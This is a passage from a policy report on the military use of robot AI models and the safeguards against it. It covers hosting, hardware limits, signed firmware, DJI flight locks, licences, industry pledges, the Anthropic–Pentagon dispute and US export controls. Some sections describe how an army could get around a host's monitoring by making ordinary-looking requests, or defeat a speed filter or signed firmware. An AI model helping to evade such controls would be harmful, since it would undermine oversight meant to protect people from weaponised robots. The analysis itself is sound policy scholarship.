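Its successor adapts better. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), reports that success on one unfamiliar robot rises from 24.4 to 75.6 percent as training data increases, compared with a rise from 13.3 to 33.3 percent for the older model. Better adaptation helps any owner who wants to retrain the model, whatever the purpose. The company tested the model mainly on stationary two-armed robots, so the card provides no safety evidence for a vehicle.

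Google DeepMind gives both on-device versions only to trusted testers. This vetting is probably the most important control, because the company cannot recall a file from a robot that never goes online. The company could encrypt the weights and make the software check a licence regularly over the internet. But that would also stop the robot working for civilian customers without a connection, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* product page advertises the model for offline use.

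Going offline can also remove a safety check. For the 2025 version, Google DeepMind used the Live API, one of its online services, to judge whether a task was safe. A robot whose signal is jammed would need a local model for this, and its owner would choose that model.

Hosting therefore makes it hard to use a particular VLA at the front, where a robot often has no connection, but it does much less to stop an army from preparing for the front. The army could have a hosted model write programs in advance, or let a hosted VLA control a robot in a depot and record the robot's movements as demonstrations for training the army's own policy. Monitoring would catch careless users, but a request to load crates looks the same whether the crates contain tiles or shells, and it could come from a civilian contractor's account.

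### Limits in the robot itself

Fine-tuning cannot change a limit that lies outside the weights. The On-Device 2 model card recommends separate low-level controllers to avoid collisions, keep the robot balanced and limit its force, along with safety mechanisms built into the hardware. For example, a cap on the current that reaches a motor limits how hard the motor can push, whatever the policy commands.

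A separate controller can also check each movement before the robot makes it. Li and colleagues describe a system, Safe-Night VLA, that includes such a filter. For the delivery robot with the half-metre rule, a simple filter could limit the speed $v$ at which the robot approaches a person:

$$v \le \alpha\,(d - 0.5)$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the person in metres and $\alpha$ is a constant the engineers choose. If $\alpha$ is 1 per second, the robot may approach at 1 metre per second from 1.5 metres away and at 0.1 metres per second from 0.6 metres, and it has to stop at 0.5 metres. An engineer who can open the settings can undo the rule by replacing 0.5 with 0.

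Manufacturers can prevent such edits with *signed firmware*. The company digitally signs the robot's built-in software with a secret key, and a chip in the robot runs only software with a valid signature. An army without the key would have to find a flaw in this check or replace the robot's control electronics. Replacing them takes skill because the new electronics must also keep the robot balanced, but engineers who succeed with one robot can repeat the change on every robot of that model.

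The bigger problem is that these limits address accidents more than attacks. Firing a weapon from a robot dog by remote control, as US Marines did, requires no change to the walking software. A maker could also give its own country's army a version without the limits, or hand over the key.

### DJI's flight locks

The longest field test of a location lock comes from DJI, the Chinese company that leads the world market for small drones. DJI introduced its flight restrictions in 2013, according to *DJI replaces geofences with advisories*, an article from AOPA, a US pilots' association. The drone compared its satellite position with a map of no-fly zones, warned the pilot when it came near one, and would not enter it (Fortune, 2015).

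Such a lock can keep a careless hobbyist away from an airport, but it has other problems in war. Someone has to put the battlefield on the map, which would also ground rescue teams and journalists there. The lock also needs a satellite signal, which armies jam. If the drone won't fly without a signal, an enemy can ground it by jamming. If it will, its owner can defeat the lock by blocking the antenna.

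In April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, DJI tried a commercial restriction instead, suspending business in both countries. Soldiers on both sides kept using its drones because volunteers and dealers could buy them elsewhere. The suspension may have made the drones more expensive and harder to get, but a company that sells cheap products through shops around the world has little control over where those products end up. Most makers of robot dogs would have the same problem.

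DJI chose to remove its flight locks in the United States. From January 13, 2025, it replaced its no-fly zones with warnings based on official aviation maps (DJI, 2025), after a similar change in the European Union in 2024. Hunterbrook's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* quotes the company as wanting to place "control back in the hands of the drone operators", who bear the final legal responsibility. The change came days after a DJI drone hit a firefighting aircraft in California. AOPA reports that some people suspected DJI of retaliating against the United States, which DJI denied.

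Whatever its motive, the company removed the restriction with a software update. Even if no owner breaks a location lock, it lasts only as long as the manufacturer wants to maintain it. Robot makers have commercial reasons to remove such locks, since customers complain when a machine won't work but seldom notice the misuse a lock prevents.

### How much do cost and delay help?

A safeguard can be worth having even if an expert can defeat it. Qi and colleagues compare model safeguards to household safes, some of which are rated to withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. They accept that the defences they broke may still make an attack harder in some cases. The forum post *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* is more pessimistic. It argues that if an attacker has an AI model that can help with the engineering, tamper resistance is largely a matter of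 making attacks harder, and that the barriers are still very low.

A safe that resists a break-in for fifteen minutes is useful because a guard or the police may arrive in that time. Nobody is likely to interrupt an army's engineers, so a safeguard has to delay them for long compared with the time they would need anyway to adapt the robot. Defeating it also has to be expensive by military standards. The PLA's notice of June 2026 set aside about $300,000 just for recordings of humanoid movement, more than the cost of the test material that O'Brien and colleagues regard as a significant obstacle.

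The availability of other models matters even more. An army will pay to break a protected model only if that model is much better than the unprotected ones. π0.5 has open weights and carried out nearly every harmful instruction in Karne and Balaji's test, so a safeguard on a rival model of similar quality would add almost nothing to the army's costs. If the best protected models were years ahead of the unprotected ones, the same safeguard could matter a good deal.

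The objection is stronger for small armed groups, which may have a few robots and no one who can retrain a policy or replace a control board. It also applies to soldiers who improvise with shop-bought equipment and need it to work within days. Signed firmware or a closed account could deter both groups from using a particular robot, though they could still steer many robots by hand.

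## Licences, terms of use and company pledges

A developer who can't prevent an army from retraining a model can still withhold permission. Anyone who publishes weights or data normally attaches a *licence*, which lets other people copy, change and use the material, often on conditions. Companies that host models or sell robots can set further terms in their contracts, and some have publicly pledged not to work on weapons. Most licences on open robot models and datasets don't mention military use. The main exception is the licensing of OpenVLA, which inherited a ban on military use from the pretrained model it was built on.

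### Robot models with borrowed terms

The OpenVLA team released its code under the MIT licence, which allows any use as long as the copyright notice stays in place. The model card gives the same licence for the weights, but the team warns in the project's code repository that the weights derive from Meta's language model Llama 2 and are subject to Meta's licence. The repository notice is the better guide, since the team could not give away rights that Meta had reserved. Meta's acceptable-use policy for Llama 2 prohibits military and warfare uses. The AI Agent Index, a database at MIT, lists no guardrails against harmful use for OpenVLA, so nothing in the model itself enforces the ban.

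π0 also has borrowed terms, but weaker ones. Physical Intelligence says it released openpi, the code and weights for π0, to contribute to a shared effort in robotics. It chose Apache 2.0, a permissive licence much like MIT's. A converted copy of the weights, *pi0-base PyTorch checkpoint*, comes with a second document from openpi, Google's Gemma Terms of Use, because π0's backbone, PaliGemma, is a Google model. Google's policy under those terms prohibits illegal and harmful activities without naming military use. Lawyers could argue about whether it covers a weapon, but it would hardly cover a supply robot. Later models may not have even this limit, because Google has since switched to Apache 2.0 for its newest open models, as Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced.

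NVIDIA has loosened the terms for GR00T over several releases. *GR00T-N1.5-3B* was for non-commercial use only. In its *EARLY ACCESS* notice introducing N1.7, NVIDIA described the new commercial licence as removing a barrier to deployment. It is unclear which licence this is, because the GitHub page gave Apache 2.0 while the model card named the NVIDIA Open Model License, as the Hugging Face user hrayo712 pointed out in *License not Apache 2.0 ?*. NVIDIA's *GR00T-N1.7-ApplePnP-V1* (2026), a version for the Unitree G1 humanoid, has a different licence, the NVIDIA Open Model Agreement.

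The two NVIDIA texts have similar names but treat safety features differently. Under the October 2025 version of the License, a user's rights end automatically if the user disables or weakens a safety guardrail without a "substantially similar" replacement that suits the new use. A company that removed the refusals from a model under this License, as Scout AI did from its own planning model, could lose its rights. Ordinary fine-tuning might also count, since it can weaken safety behaviour by accident. The License also requires users to follow NVIDIA's *Trustworthy AI* terms, but these prohibit only uses that break the law.

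NVIDIA (2026) dropped both conditions in the Agreement, released in April, and made the licence irrevocable, except against users who sue over copyright or patents. Users still have to obey export and sanctions laws. The Linux Foundation (2026) says future GR00T releases will use OpenMDW-1.1, another permissive licence.

NVIDIA's terms for its other software can be more restrictive. Its general technology terms prohibit use in military systems, and in other systems where a failure could kill someone, unless a product agreement allows it. The same clause covers aircraft electronics and medical devices, so NVIDIA is probably more concerned about liability than about military use. A developer who may use GR00T's weights freely could still need permission to use other NVIDIA software on the same robot.

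The datasets Open X-Embodiment and DROID use CC BY 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that allows any use with credit, although some of the datasets pooled in Open X-Embodiment have their own terms. AgiBot World, a Chinese collection of more than a million recordings, uses a Creative Commons licence that prohibits commercial use.

| Model or dataset | Licence | Military use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | MIT for the code; Meta's Llama 2 licence also covers the weights | Banned for the weights |
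| π0 (openpi) | Apache 2.0, with Google's Gemma terms | Not mentioned |
| GR00T N1.5 | NVIDIA's non-commercial licence | Non-commercial use only |
| GR00T N1.7 | Apache 2.0 or NVIDIA Open Model License, depending on the page | Not mentioned |
| GR00T N1.7 for the Unitree G1 | NVIDIA Open Model Agreement | Not mentioned |
| Open X-Embodiment | CC BY 4.0, with exceptions for some datasets | Not mentioned |
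| DROID | CC BY 4.0 | Not mentioned |
| AgiBot World | CC BY-NC-SA 4.0 | Not mentioned; non-commercial use only |

A ban on commercial use is a poor substitute for a ban on military use. Creative Commons defines commercial use as use mainly intended for commercial advantage or payment. That clearly covers a start-up that sells packing robots, and it covers an arms company too. But a military university that trains a policy for its own army could argue that it isn't selling anything.

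### Why open-source licences don't limit purpose

A permissive licence grants nearly every right the owner has and imposes few conditions. It does not list approved uses, so a licence that does not mention armies gives them the same permission as everyone else.

The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit organisation that approves open-source licences, rejects licences that restrict what the work may be used for. Its definition of open source rules out discrimination against people or groups and against fields of endeavour. When the Linux Foundation submitted OpenMDW-1.1 for approval, Dolan affirmed in *For Approval* that the licence met both requirements. A developer can still publish weights under a licence that bans their use in weapons, but they would not qualify as open source under this definition.

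A practical reason for the rule is that a robot's software may combine hundreds of components by different authors. If one author prohibited military use, another animal testing and a third oil drilling, anyone who built a robot would have to check every list and settle the contradictions. Bans are also hard to word well. A ban on all military use would block mine clearance and field hospitals too, and a ban on "harm" would leave it unclear which uses are prohibited.

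The main argument against the rule is that a trained model, unlike a file format, is not a neutral component. Its developers know what it can do and may be the only people able to refuse military use before the weights spread. This argument is more convincing for a model trained to track people than for π0, whose skills are equally useful in a kitchen and a military depot. Many developers choose a permissive licence because it attracts users. A ban on military use would drive some customers away and do little to stop an army willing to ignore it.

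### Licences that ban particular uses

A *behavioural-use licence* lets people copy and change a model but prohibits certain uses, and anyone who passes the model on must pass on the same restrictions. The best-known family, the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), spread in 2022 with the language model BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion. Only some of these licences ban military use. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, released its text dataset Dolma in 2023 under a licence that prohibited use for military weapons and military surveillance. It replaced that licence with a permissive one a year later.

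Meta's Llama terms allow most commercial uses, but the acceptable-use policy prohibits military applications, warfare and espionage. Reuters reported on November 1, 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had built a military chatbot from an early Llama model. Meta called the use unauthorised, but could not take back the copy the researchers already had.

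Three days later, Meta announced that US defence and national security agencies could use Llama, as could contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Anduril. It extended the exception to close US allies and later to more of them. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that the United States would benefit if American open models did better than Chinese ones. The ban still applied to other armies. A US contractor might now have Meta's permission to use OpenVLA, depending on whether the exception covers a model derived from Llama 2. The PLA could download the same file but did not have permission to use it.

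A model's licence may not bind the organisation that uses the model. Under Meta's *LLAMA 3.1 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2024), someone who accepts the terms for an employer must have the legal authority to bind that employer. A junior engineer at an army laboratory who clicks "accept" probably lacks that authority. Meta would then have to rely on copyright, and it is uncertain whether copyright protects model weights.

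### The 2022 open letter

In October 2022, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree jointly pledged that "we will not weaponize our advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" (quoted in Michigan Tech's *Leading robotics firms say general purpose robots should not be weaponized*, 2022). They made the same promise for the software that enables such robots, and said they would not support others in weaponising the robots or the software. According to Open Robotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (2022), they had discussed the problem for a year before publishing the pledge.

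The signatories had both safety and business reasons. Their letter, quoted in Fortune (2022), warned that arming widely available robots that can reach "previously inaccessible locations where people live and work" creates new risks. The signatories also feared that armed robots would damage public trust in all robots. Videos of armed robots already existed, and Robotics 24/7's *Major Robotics Vendors Sign Letter Denouncing Weaponizing General-Purpose Robots* noted that users had modified several machines, including Boston Dynamics' robot dog Spot, without authorisation.

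The letter does not rule out military customers. The signatories said they took no issue with existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement. A news report, *Boston Dynamics* really *does not want you to add weapons*, pointed to "sizable caveats" and observed that the letter was mostly about misuse by the public. In 2014, Clearpath had similarly promised not to build killer robots but said it would keep its military clients. Selling a robot to an army therefore does not in itself breach the pledge. For example, Agility's Digit can inspect Air Force planes without breaking the pledge because the robot carries no weapon.

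The pledge doesn't define "weaponize", so it is unclear whether a signatory could sell a robot that finds targets for artillery or loads a mortar. The reference to general-purpose robots seems to allow a signatory to build a separate, purpose-made armed machine, but the promise about software would rule out most such machines, since they would probably need the same walking and balancing programs.

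Unitree's record is the hardest to reconcile with the letter, because its robots have since appeared with rifles on their backs. The company denies involvement. If outsiders bought the robots and added the weapons, Unitree kept its promise not to arm them. Its compliance with the pledge to review customers' intended applications is more doubtful, because one university customer had named weapon science as the purpose of its purchase. But the signatories promised such reviews only "when possible", and it is not known whether Unitree saw the document stating that purpose, so the evidence does not establish a breach.

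The letter has no monitoring body and no penalty. The signatories also asked governments to act, apparently because they did not expect to solve the problem alone. According to Robotics and Automation News' *Open letter*, they asked policymakers to promote safe use and prohibit misuse.

### Companies that refuse defence work and companies that seek it

Figure, a Californian humanoid maker, has a much stricter policy than the letter's. In its founding plan, Brett Adcock wrote that the company would not place humanoids in military or defence applications, or in any role that requires harming people. Under that rule, Figure couldn't accept an aircraft inspection contract like Agility's. 1X markets its NEO humanoid for homes, but choosing a market is a weaker commitment than a promise about customers, and a company can change its market quickly, as Foundation did in 2025.

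After employees protested against its work on a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, Google pledged in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons. It removed that pledge in February 2025. In a post the same day, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and a colleague argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together on national security, among other aims. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that Google's Gemini was already on the Pentagon's AI portal when Grok and ChatGPT joined it in August. The portal gives staff access to general models, so Gemini's presence there is not evidence that the Pentagon uses Gemini Robotics.

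OpenAI removed its blanket ban on military use in January 2024. In *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) used records obtained through a lawsuit to describe an "intimate relationship" between the US military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

Companies that want defence work, such as Scout AI and Foundation, argue that robots can take risks in place of soldiers and that rivals will build them anyway. Some supporters add that an elected government, not a company, should decide how a country defends itself. This argument is strong for a democracy under attack, but it depends on the government following its own laws and on those laws keeping up with the technology. Companies that refuse defence work worry about reliability and about the trust of customers and staff. Household robot makers have an especially good commercial reason to refuse, because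 few people want a robot at home if they have seen the same model carrying a weapon.

A company's refusal, like a technical safeguard, does little to hinder an army that can get something just as good elsewhere. If Figure turns down an order, the army can go to Foundation. Pledges by a few leading companies can therefore delay military use of the best technology, but they can't keep the whole field civilian.

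### Who could enforce a licence against an army?

A developer has to discover a breach before it can enforce a licence, and breaches are difficult to discover when users have downloaded the weights. The Llama case became known because the Chinese researchers published a paper.

To enforce the licence, the developer then has to sue. NVIDIA's licence and agreement both give exclusive jurisdiction to courts in Santa Clara County, California, which have no practical power over a laboratory in Changsha or Moscow. Foreign states are also immune from many lawsuits in the United States. Commercial activity is an exception, but even a developer who won could not collect by seizing military property, which US law protects. A lawsuit in the army's own country would depend on judges willing to rule against the army. A licence therefore works against a foreign army mainly through third parties with something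 to lose, such as a contractor with customers, offices or bank accounts abroad, or a university that wants to keep publishing with foreign partners.

If the US government infringes a copyright, or a contractor does so with its authorisation, the owner can claim money in the US Court of Federal Claims but cannot get an order to stop the use. A developer whose licence forbids use in weapons might therefore receive compensation while a weapon containing its model stayed in service.

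Terms on a hosted model are easier to enforce because the company controls access. But a government that depends on the model may see that control as a threat, as Anthropic found in 2026.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but kept two prohibitions, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events from the court's opinion. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24, he told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to accept such a term within three days. Anthropic refused, and on March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk. Three days later, the Pentagon ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

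The Pentagon argued that the limits were unnecessary because law and military policy already covered these uses, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. If the limits duplicated existing rules, accepting them would have put few new restrictions on the Pentagon. But the Pentagon can change its own policies, whereas it would need Anthropic's agreement to change the contract. Amodei also objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds that current models are not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person.

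The Pentagon had acted under two laws, and two courts reached opposite results. On August 27, US District Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation. She found that officials wanted to punish Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising the government (Huamani, *Judge*, 2026). She also noted that the Pentagon kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

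On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because of the company's opinions. The majority relied heavily on how Claude works. Anthropic trains restrictions into the model, and these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in an overseas military operation. The majority concluded that the Pentagon had reason to doubt whether Claude would perform when needed.

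The ruling depends heavily on how broadly one reads the 2018 law behind it, which defines supply-chain risk as the danger that someone may sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise manipulate it in order to disrupt its use. An openly declared restriction differs from a hidden defect because the buyer knows about it and can choose another product. For an officer in the middle of an operation, however, an unexpected refusal may have the same effect as a hidden defect. CCIA, a technology industry association, criticises the decision in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for widening the definition and leaving contractors uncertain. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported that Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing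 Pentagon demands.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote on November 20, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast. The Pentagon has treated the designation as valid. After Lin's ruling, Under Secretary Emil Michael said the designation still applied to the department and the defence industry, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

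The dispute gave the Pentagon a strong reason to change suppliers, and other companies were willing to take Anthropic's place. OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the government's action against Anthropic, and xAI also accepted the Pentagon's terms. By September, the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Anthropic's refusal did the company serious harm and kept only its own model out of the uses it objected to.

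A robot company that hosts its control model and prohibits weapons use could face similar pressure. The 2018 law covers information technology, which would probably include a cloud service that controls robots. Small companies would be less able than Anthropic to pay for months of litigation, so many might accept an "any lawful use" clause or avoid military customers.

Open weights let an army avoid this kind of argument. OpenAI released two open models under Apache 2.0 in August 2025, asking users only to obey the law. CSET's *OpenAI’s Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025), a summary of a WIRED article, describes strong interest from the US military and its contractors, who want systems they can run offline and customise. An army that has its own copy does not need OpenAI's agreement to retrain it. The best open models are some months behind the best closed ones in capability,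 but that may matter little for steering a supply vehicle or planning a patrol.

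## Export controls and other law

A licence is useful only if the developer notices a breach and can sue. A government that controls exports can investigate for itself, and it can fine or imprison people who export without permission. This makes export controls a stronger tool against military use, and they can stop a company from selling help to a foreign army. Their large gap is that they generally don't apply to a model that anyone can download.

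### What an item is and who will use it

Most export controls on civilian technology concern *dual-use items*, which are goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. A *control list* sets limits on technical features, such as a camera's frame rate, and exporters need a licence to send items that exceed those limits to many countries. An *end-use control* depends on who will use the item or for what purpose, so it can cover an ordinary laptop being sent to a missile factory.

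Western control lists are based on the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agree on which weapons and dual-use items to control. Wassenaar cannot stop shipments itself, so its members write its decisions into their own law. The United States adopted the changes members agreed on in December 2019 through a rule published in March 2021 (Federal Register, *Export Administration Regulations Implementation of Wassenaar Arrangement 2019 Plenary Decisions*, 2021). The EU copies the entries into an annex to its dual-use regulation, with the same numbering. The group decides by consensus and includes Russia, which makes new entries hard to agree on. China is not a member but has its own control list.

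The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains the American export control list. The eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* uses the label EAR99 for items that fall under the export regulations but are not on the list. An exporter can normally send an EAR99 item abroad without a licence, unless the destination, user or purpose is restricted.

Under the 2025 text of section 744.21, the main US rule on military users, exporters needed a licence to send the Russian military any item covered by the regulations. For the Chinese military, they needed one only for items listed in a supplement to the rule, mostly machine tools, electronics, sensors and aircraft parts. BIS can extend the licence requirement case by case by sending a company a letter that names a particular item or customer. It can also add a foreign organisation to its Entity List, which usually means exporters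 need a licence to send that organisation any item covered by the regulations. The National University of Defense Technology, the PLA university that sought a humanoid system in 2025, has been on that list since 2015.

The EU's 2021 regulation controls unlisted items for "military end-use" in countries under an arms embargo, but it defines that term more narrowly, mainly as building an item into a weapon or using it to develop, make or maintain one. An unmodified robot that soldiers use to carry water would probably not qualify. EU sanctions on Russia go much further, and member states can add their own rules. China's 2020 Export Control Law also lets the government require a licence for an unlisted item that may endanger national security.

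### Selling a humanoid to a foreign army

Suppose a US company makes a humanoid robot for warehouses. It has published the weights of one policy, keeps the weights of a better one private, and fine-tunes policies for customers. A foreign army wants the robot, both policies, and the fine-tuning service.

The robot entry on the Wassenaar list, 2B007, covers only robots designed for places with explosive munitions, robots that can withstand very high doses of radiation, and robots that work more than 30 kilometres above the ground. An earlier version also covered robots that could analyse a scene in three dimensions, in real time, and change their own programs accordingly, which is close to a description of a robot running a VLA. Wassenaar's members dropped this part in 2017, and the Bureau of Industry and Security revised the US entry to match. The entry therefore doesn't cover an ordinary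 warehouse humanoid, although it might cover one built specially for an ammunition store.

A separate US entry covers other robots that use sensor feedback in real time to generate or modify their programs. That description fits a humanoid controlled by a VLA fairly well. But the entry is controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, so on its own it requires a licence for exports to just a few countries, such as Iran and North Korea.

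When the US export control list puts "robot" in quotation marks, the term has the meaning given in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms*. That definition covers mechanisms for manipulation that can position materials, parts or tools in three dimensions, and it excludes machines that work only by remote control. A robot dog without an arm may not qualify, because it moves only itself.

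The robot's sensors may need a licence even if the robot does not. Entry 6A003 covers many thermal cameras but is less strict about those that record nine or fewer frames a second, which is too slow for driving fast at night. Section 744.9 also requires a licence for some cameras and optical sights if the customer is a military user. A company could avoid these requirements by shipping the humanoid with ordinary colour cameras, and the army could then add thermal ones from another supplier.

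If the company arms the robot, it falls under a different set of rules, the US State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). These cover everything on the US Munitions List, including armed ground vehicles and firearms specially designed to track a target or fire automatically. Lawyers could argue about whether a walking humanoid is a ground vehicle, but it would be much harder to argue that a self-aiming rifle on the robot's shoulder isn't on the list. The State Department's policy is to refuse licences for exports to China and Russia.

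### Published and unpublished weights

The US export regulations do not apply to published software or technology. Under section 734.7, publishing means making it available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, for example by posting it on a website anyone can visit. The exclusion applies whoever the user is, so a laboratory on the Entity List can download an open model such as π0 without anyone needing an export licence. The EU and Wassenaar lists have a similar exception for material in the public domain.

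The exclusion is less clear for models with partial restrictions. A model probably still counts as published if its download page asks for a name and an email address, but probably not if only approved researchers can download the file and they may not share it. A licence that bans military use but allows copying falls between these cases, because it restricts what people do with the weights more than who receives them.

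The exclusion also has exceptions. The regulations still cover some published encryption software and certain published files for 3D-printing guns. The Commerce Department could write a similar exception for robot model weights but has not done so.

The regulations still apply to a company's other help when it has published the model. If its engineers email the army unpublished advice on adapting the open model to a tracked vehicle, the advice itself counts as technology. An engineer who shares such technology with a foreign colleague inside the United States also makes a "deemed export", which can need a licence just as an email abroad can.

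The company's unpublished policy falls under the regulations, but no entry covers it. A general policy for moving boxes is not specially designed for a listed robot, so it is probably EAR99. The company needs a licence to send it to the Russian military or to an organisation on the Entity List. Section 744.21 might not require one for an ordinary Chinese army unit, since the supplement does not list EAR99 software.

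Fine-tuning can change a robot policy's legal category. Once a company has trained the policy to aim a rifle on a particular gun mount, the weights are arguably software for a weapon and subject to ITAR. Most of the parameters may be nearly the same as before, and a regulator who looked only at the file could not easily tell the two versions apart.

### Fine-tuning as a defence service

Under ITAR, a company provides a *defence service* if it helps foreigners to design, build, modify or use a weapon or another item on the Munitions List. Training foreign forces also counts. Help can qualify even if it takes place entirely in the United States and relies on public information. A company would therefore need the State Department's approval to fine-tune an open model to control an ally's armed robot, even though the ally's army could download the original model for free.

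Helping an army use a humanoid robot only to carry water is probably not a defence service. The humanoid is not on the Munitions List, so helping soldiers use it is a defence service only if the help amounts to military training. Artillery spotting is a harder case, because the robot carries no weapon but sends video to the people firing the artillery.

The Commerce Department's rules mostly cover items rather than services. An important exception forbids Americans to support military-intelligence users in China, Russia and several other countries without a licence, even if no American item crosses a border. The EU controls technical assistance for military uses in embargoed countries, but only if the assistance relates to listed dual-use items, and an ordinary humanoid is not listed.

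| What the US company supplies | Army of a US ally | Chinese army | Russian army |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unarmed warehouse humanoid | Usually no licence, unless a sensor needs one | Depends on the parts, the unit and any letter from BIS | Licence required |
| Published weights | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| Unpublished general policy | Usually no licence | Depends on the unit and any letter from BIS | Licence required |
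| Fine-tuning for supply work | Probably no licence | Licence for military intelligence; otherwise depends on what the company sends | Licence required for the resulting weights |
| Fine-tuning for an armed robot | State Department approval | State Department policy of refusal | State Department policy of refusal |

The law is therefore strictest about the last step, adapting the technology to a weapon, and most lenient about the open model, where most of the civilian investment went. This is reasonable if armies need foreign help with the last step, but it does much less to restrain an army with its own machine-learning engineers.

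### The 2025 control on model weights

The United States briefly had an export control written specifically for AI weights. In January 2025, a few days before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule mainly concerned advanced chips, but it also created entry 4E091 for the weights of certain advanced models, which BIS described as "closed-weight dual-use AI models".

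The entry defined an advanced model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Faegre Drinker, 2025). Open models were exempt, and so were closed models less powerful than the best open ones, even if they exceeded the threshold (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*).

Robot models would not have come close. A standard estimate of the operations $C$ needed to train a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens is

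$$C \approx 6ND$$

π0 has 3.3 billion parameters, so it would reach the threshold only after training on

$$D = \frac{10^{26}}{6 \times 3.3 \times 10^{9}} \approx 5 \times 10^{15}$$

tokens, or 5,000 trillion. That is more than 300 times as much as the 15 trillion used for Llama 3. Even RT-2, with 55 billion parameters, would have needed about 300 trillion tokens. π0 would have been exempt anyway because its weights are open.

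A closed VLA built on one of the largest general models could be an exception, if the count included the backbone's training. The rule might also have covered the general models that write control programs for drones, but it restricted the export of weights, which users of those models normally don't receive.

Khlaaf, West and Whittaker had already criticised compute thresholds in *Mind the Gap* (2024), arguing that equally capable copies of large models can take far less computation to train, and that thresholds miss narrow models built for particular military purposes. Robot policies are a clear example of models that thresholds miss, because a threshold low enough to include π0 would also have covered a great many ordinary language models.

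The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* also indirectly affected cloud companies. It warned them about helping a company headquartered outside a group of trusted countries to train a model above the threshold. They were supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights. A robot-control model for a foreign army would have been far too small to trigger the warning.

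On May 13, 2025, two days before most exporters had to comply with the rule, Commerce announced that it would not enforce it and planned to rescind it, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by GAO, Congress's audit office. BIS sent a final replacement rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, but withdrew it in March, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported. The old rule stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until BIS removed most of it on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the removal included 4E091, so AI weights no longer have their own entry.

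### A letter to one company and a limit on data centres

On June 12, 2026, while 4E091 was dormant, the US Commerce Department restricted exports of two AI models without using a control-list entry. It sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to export its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*, cites a Reuters report that the government feared military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia would use the models.

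The result was much broader than that concern. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all its customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Commerce lifted the requirement on June 30, ending what Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) called an 18-day standoff.

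According to Mayer Brown, the government had never before extended export controls to a model and to providing access to it. BIS had earlier advised that letting a foreign customer use computing power remotely was a service, not an export. If the new approach survives a legal challenge, it could also apply to a company that runs a robot policy on its own servers and sends only the actions to a foreign army. A robot company could more easily obey a similar letter if it had a few dozen customers and had already vetted them all.

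The November 2026 rule imposes an end-use control instead of a limit on models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that will provide a "significant" amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The stated aim is to stop these companies from training or running advanced models that could support military and intelligence work. Shopping sites and social media companies can still rent chips for their recommendation systems.

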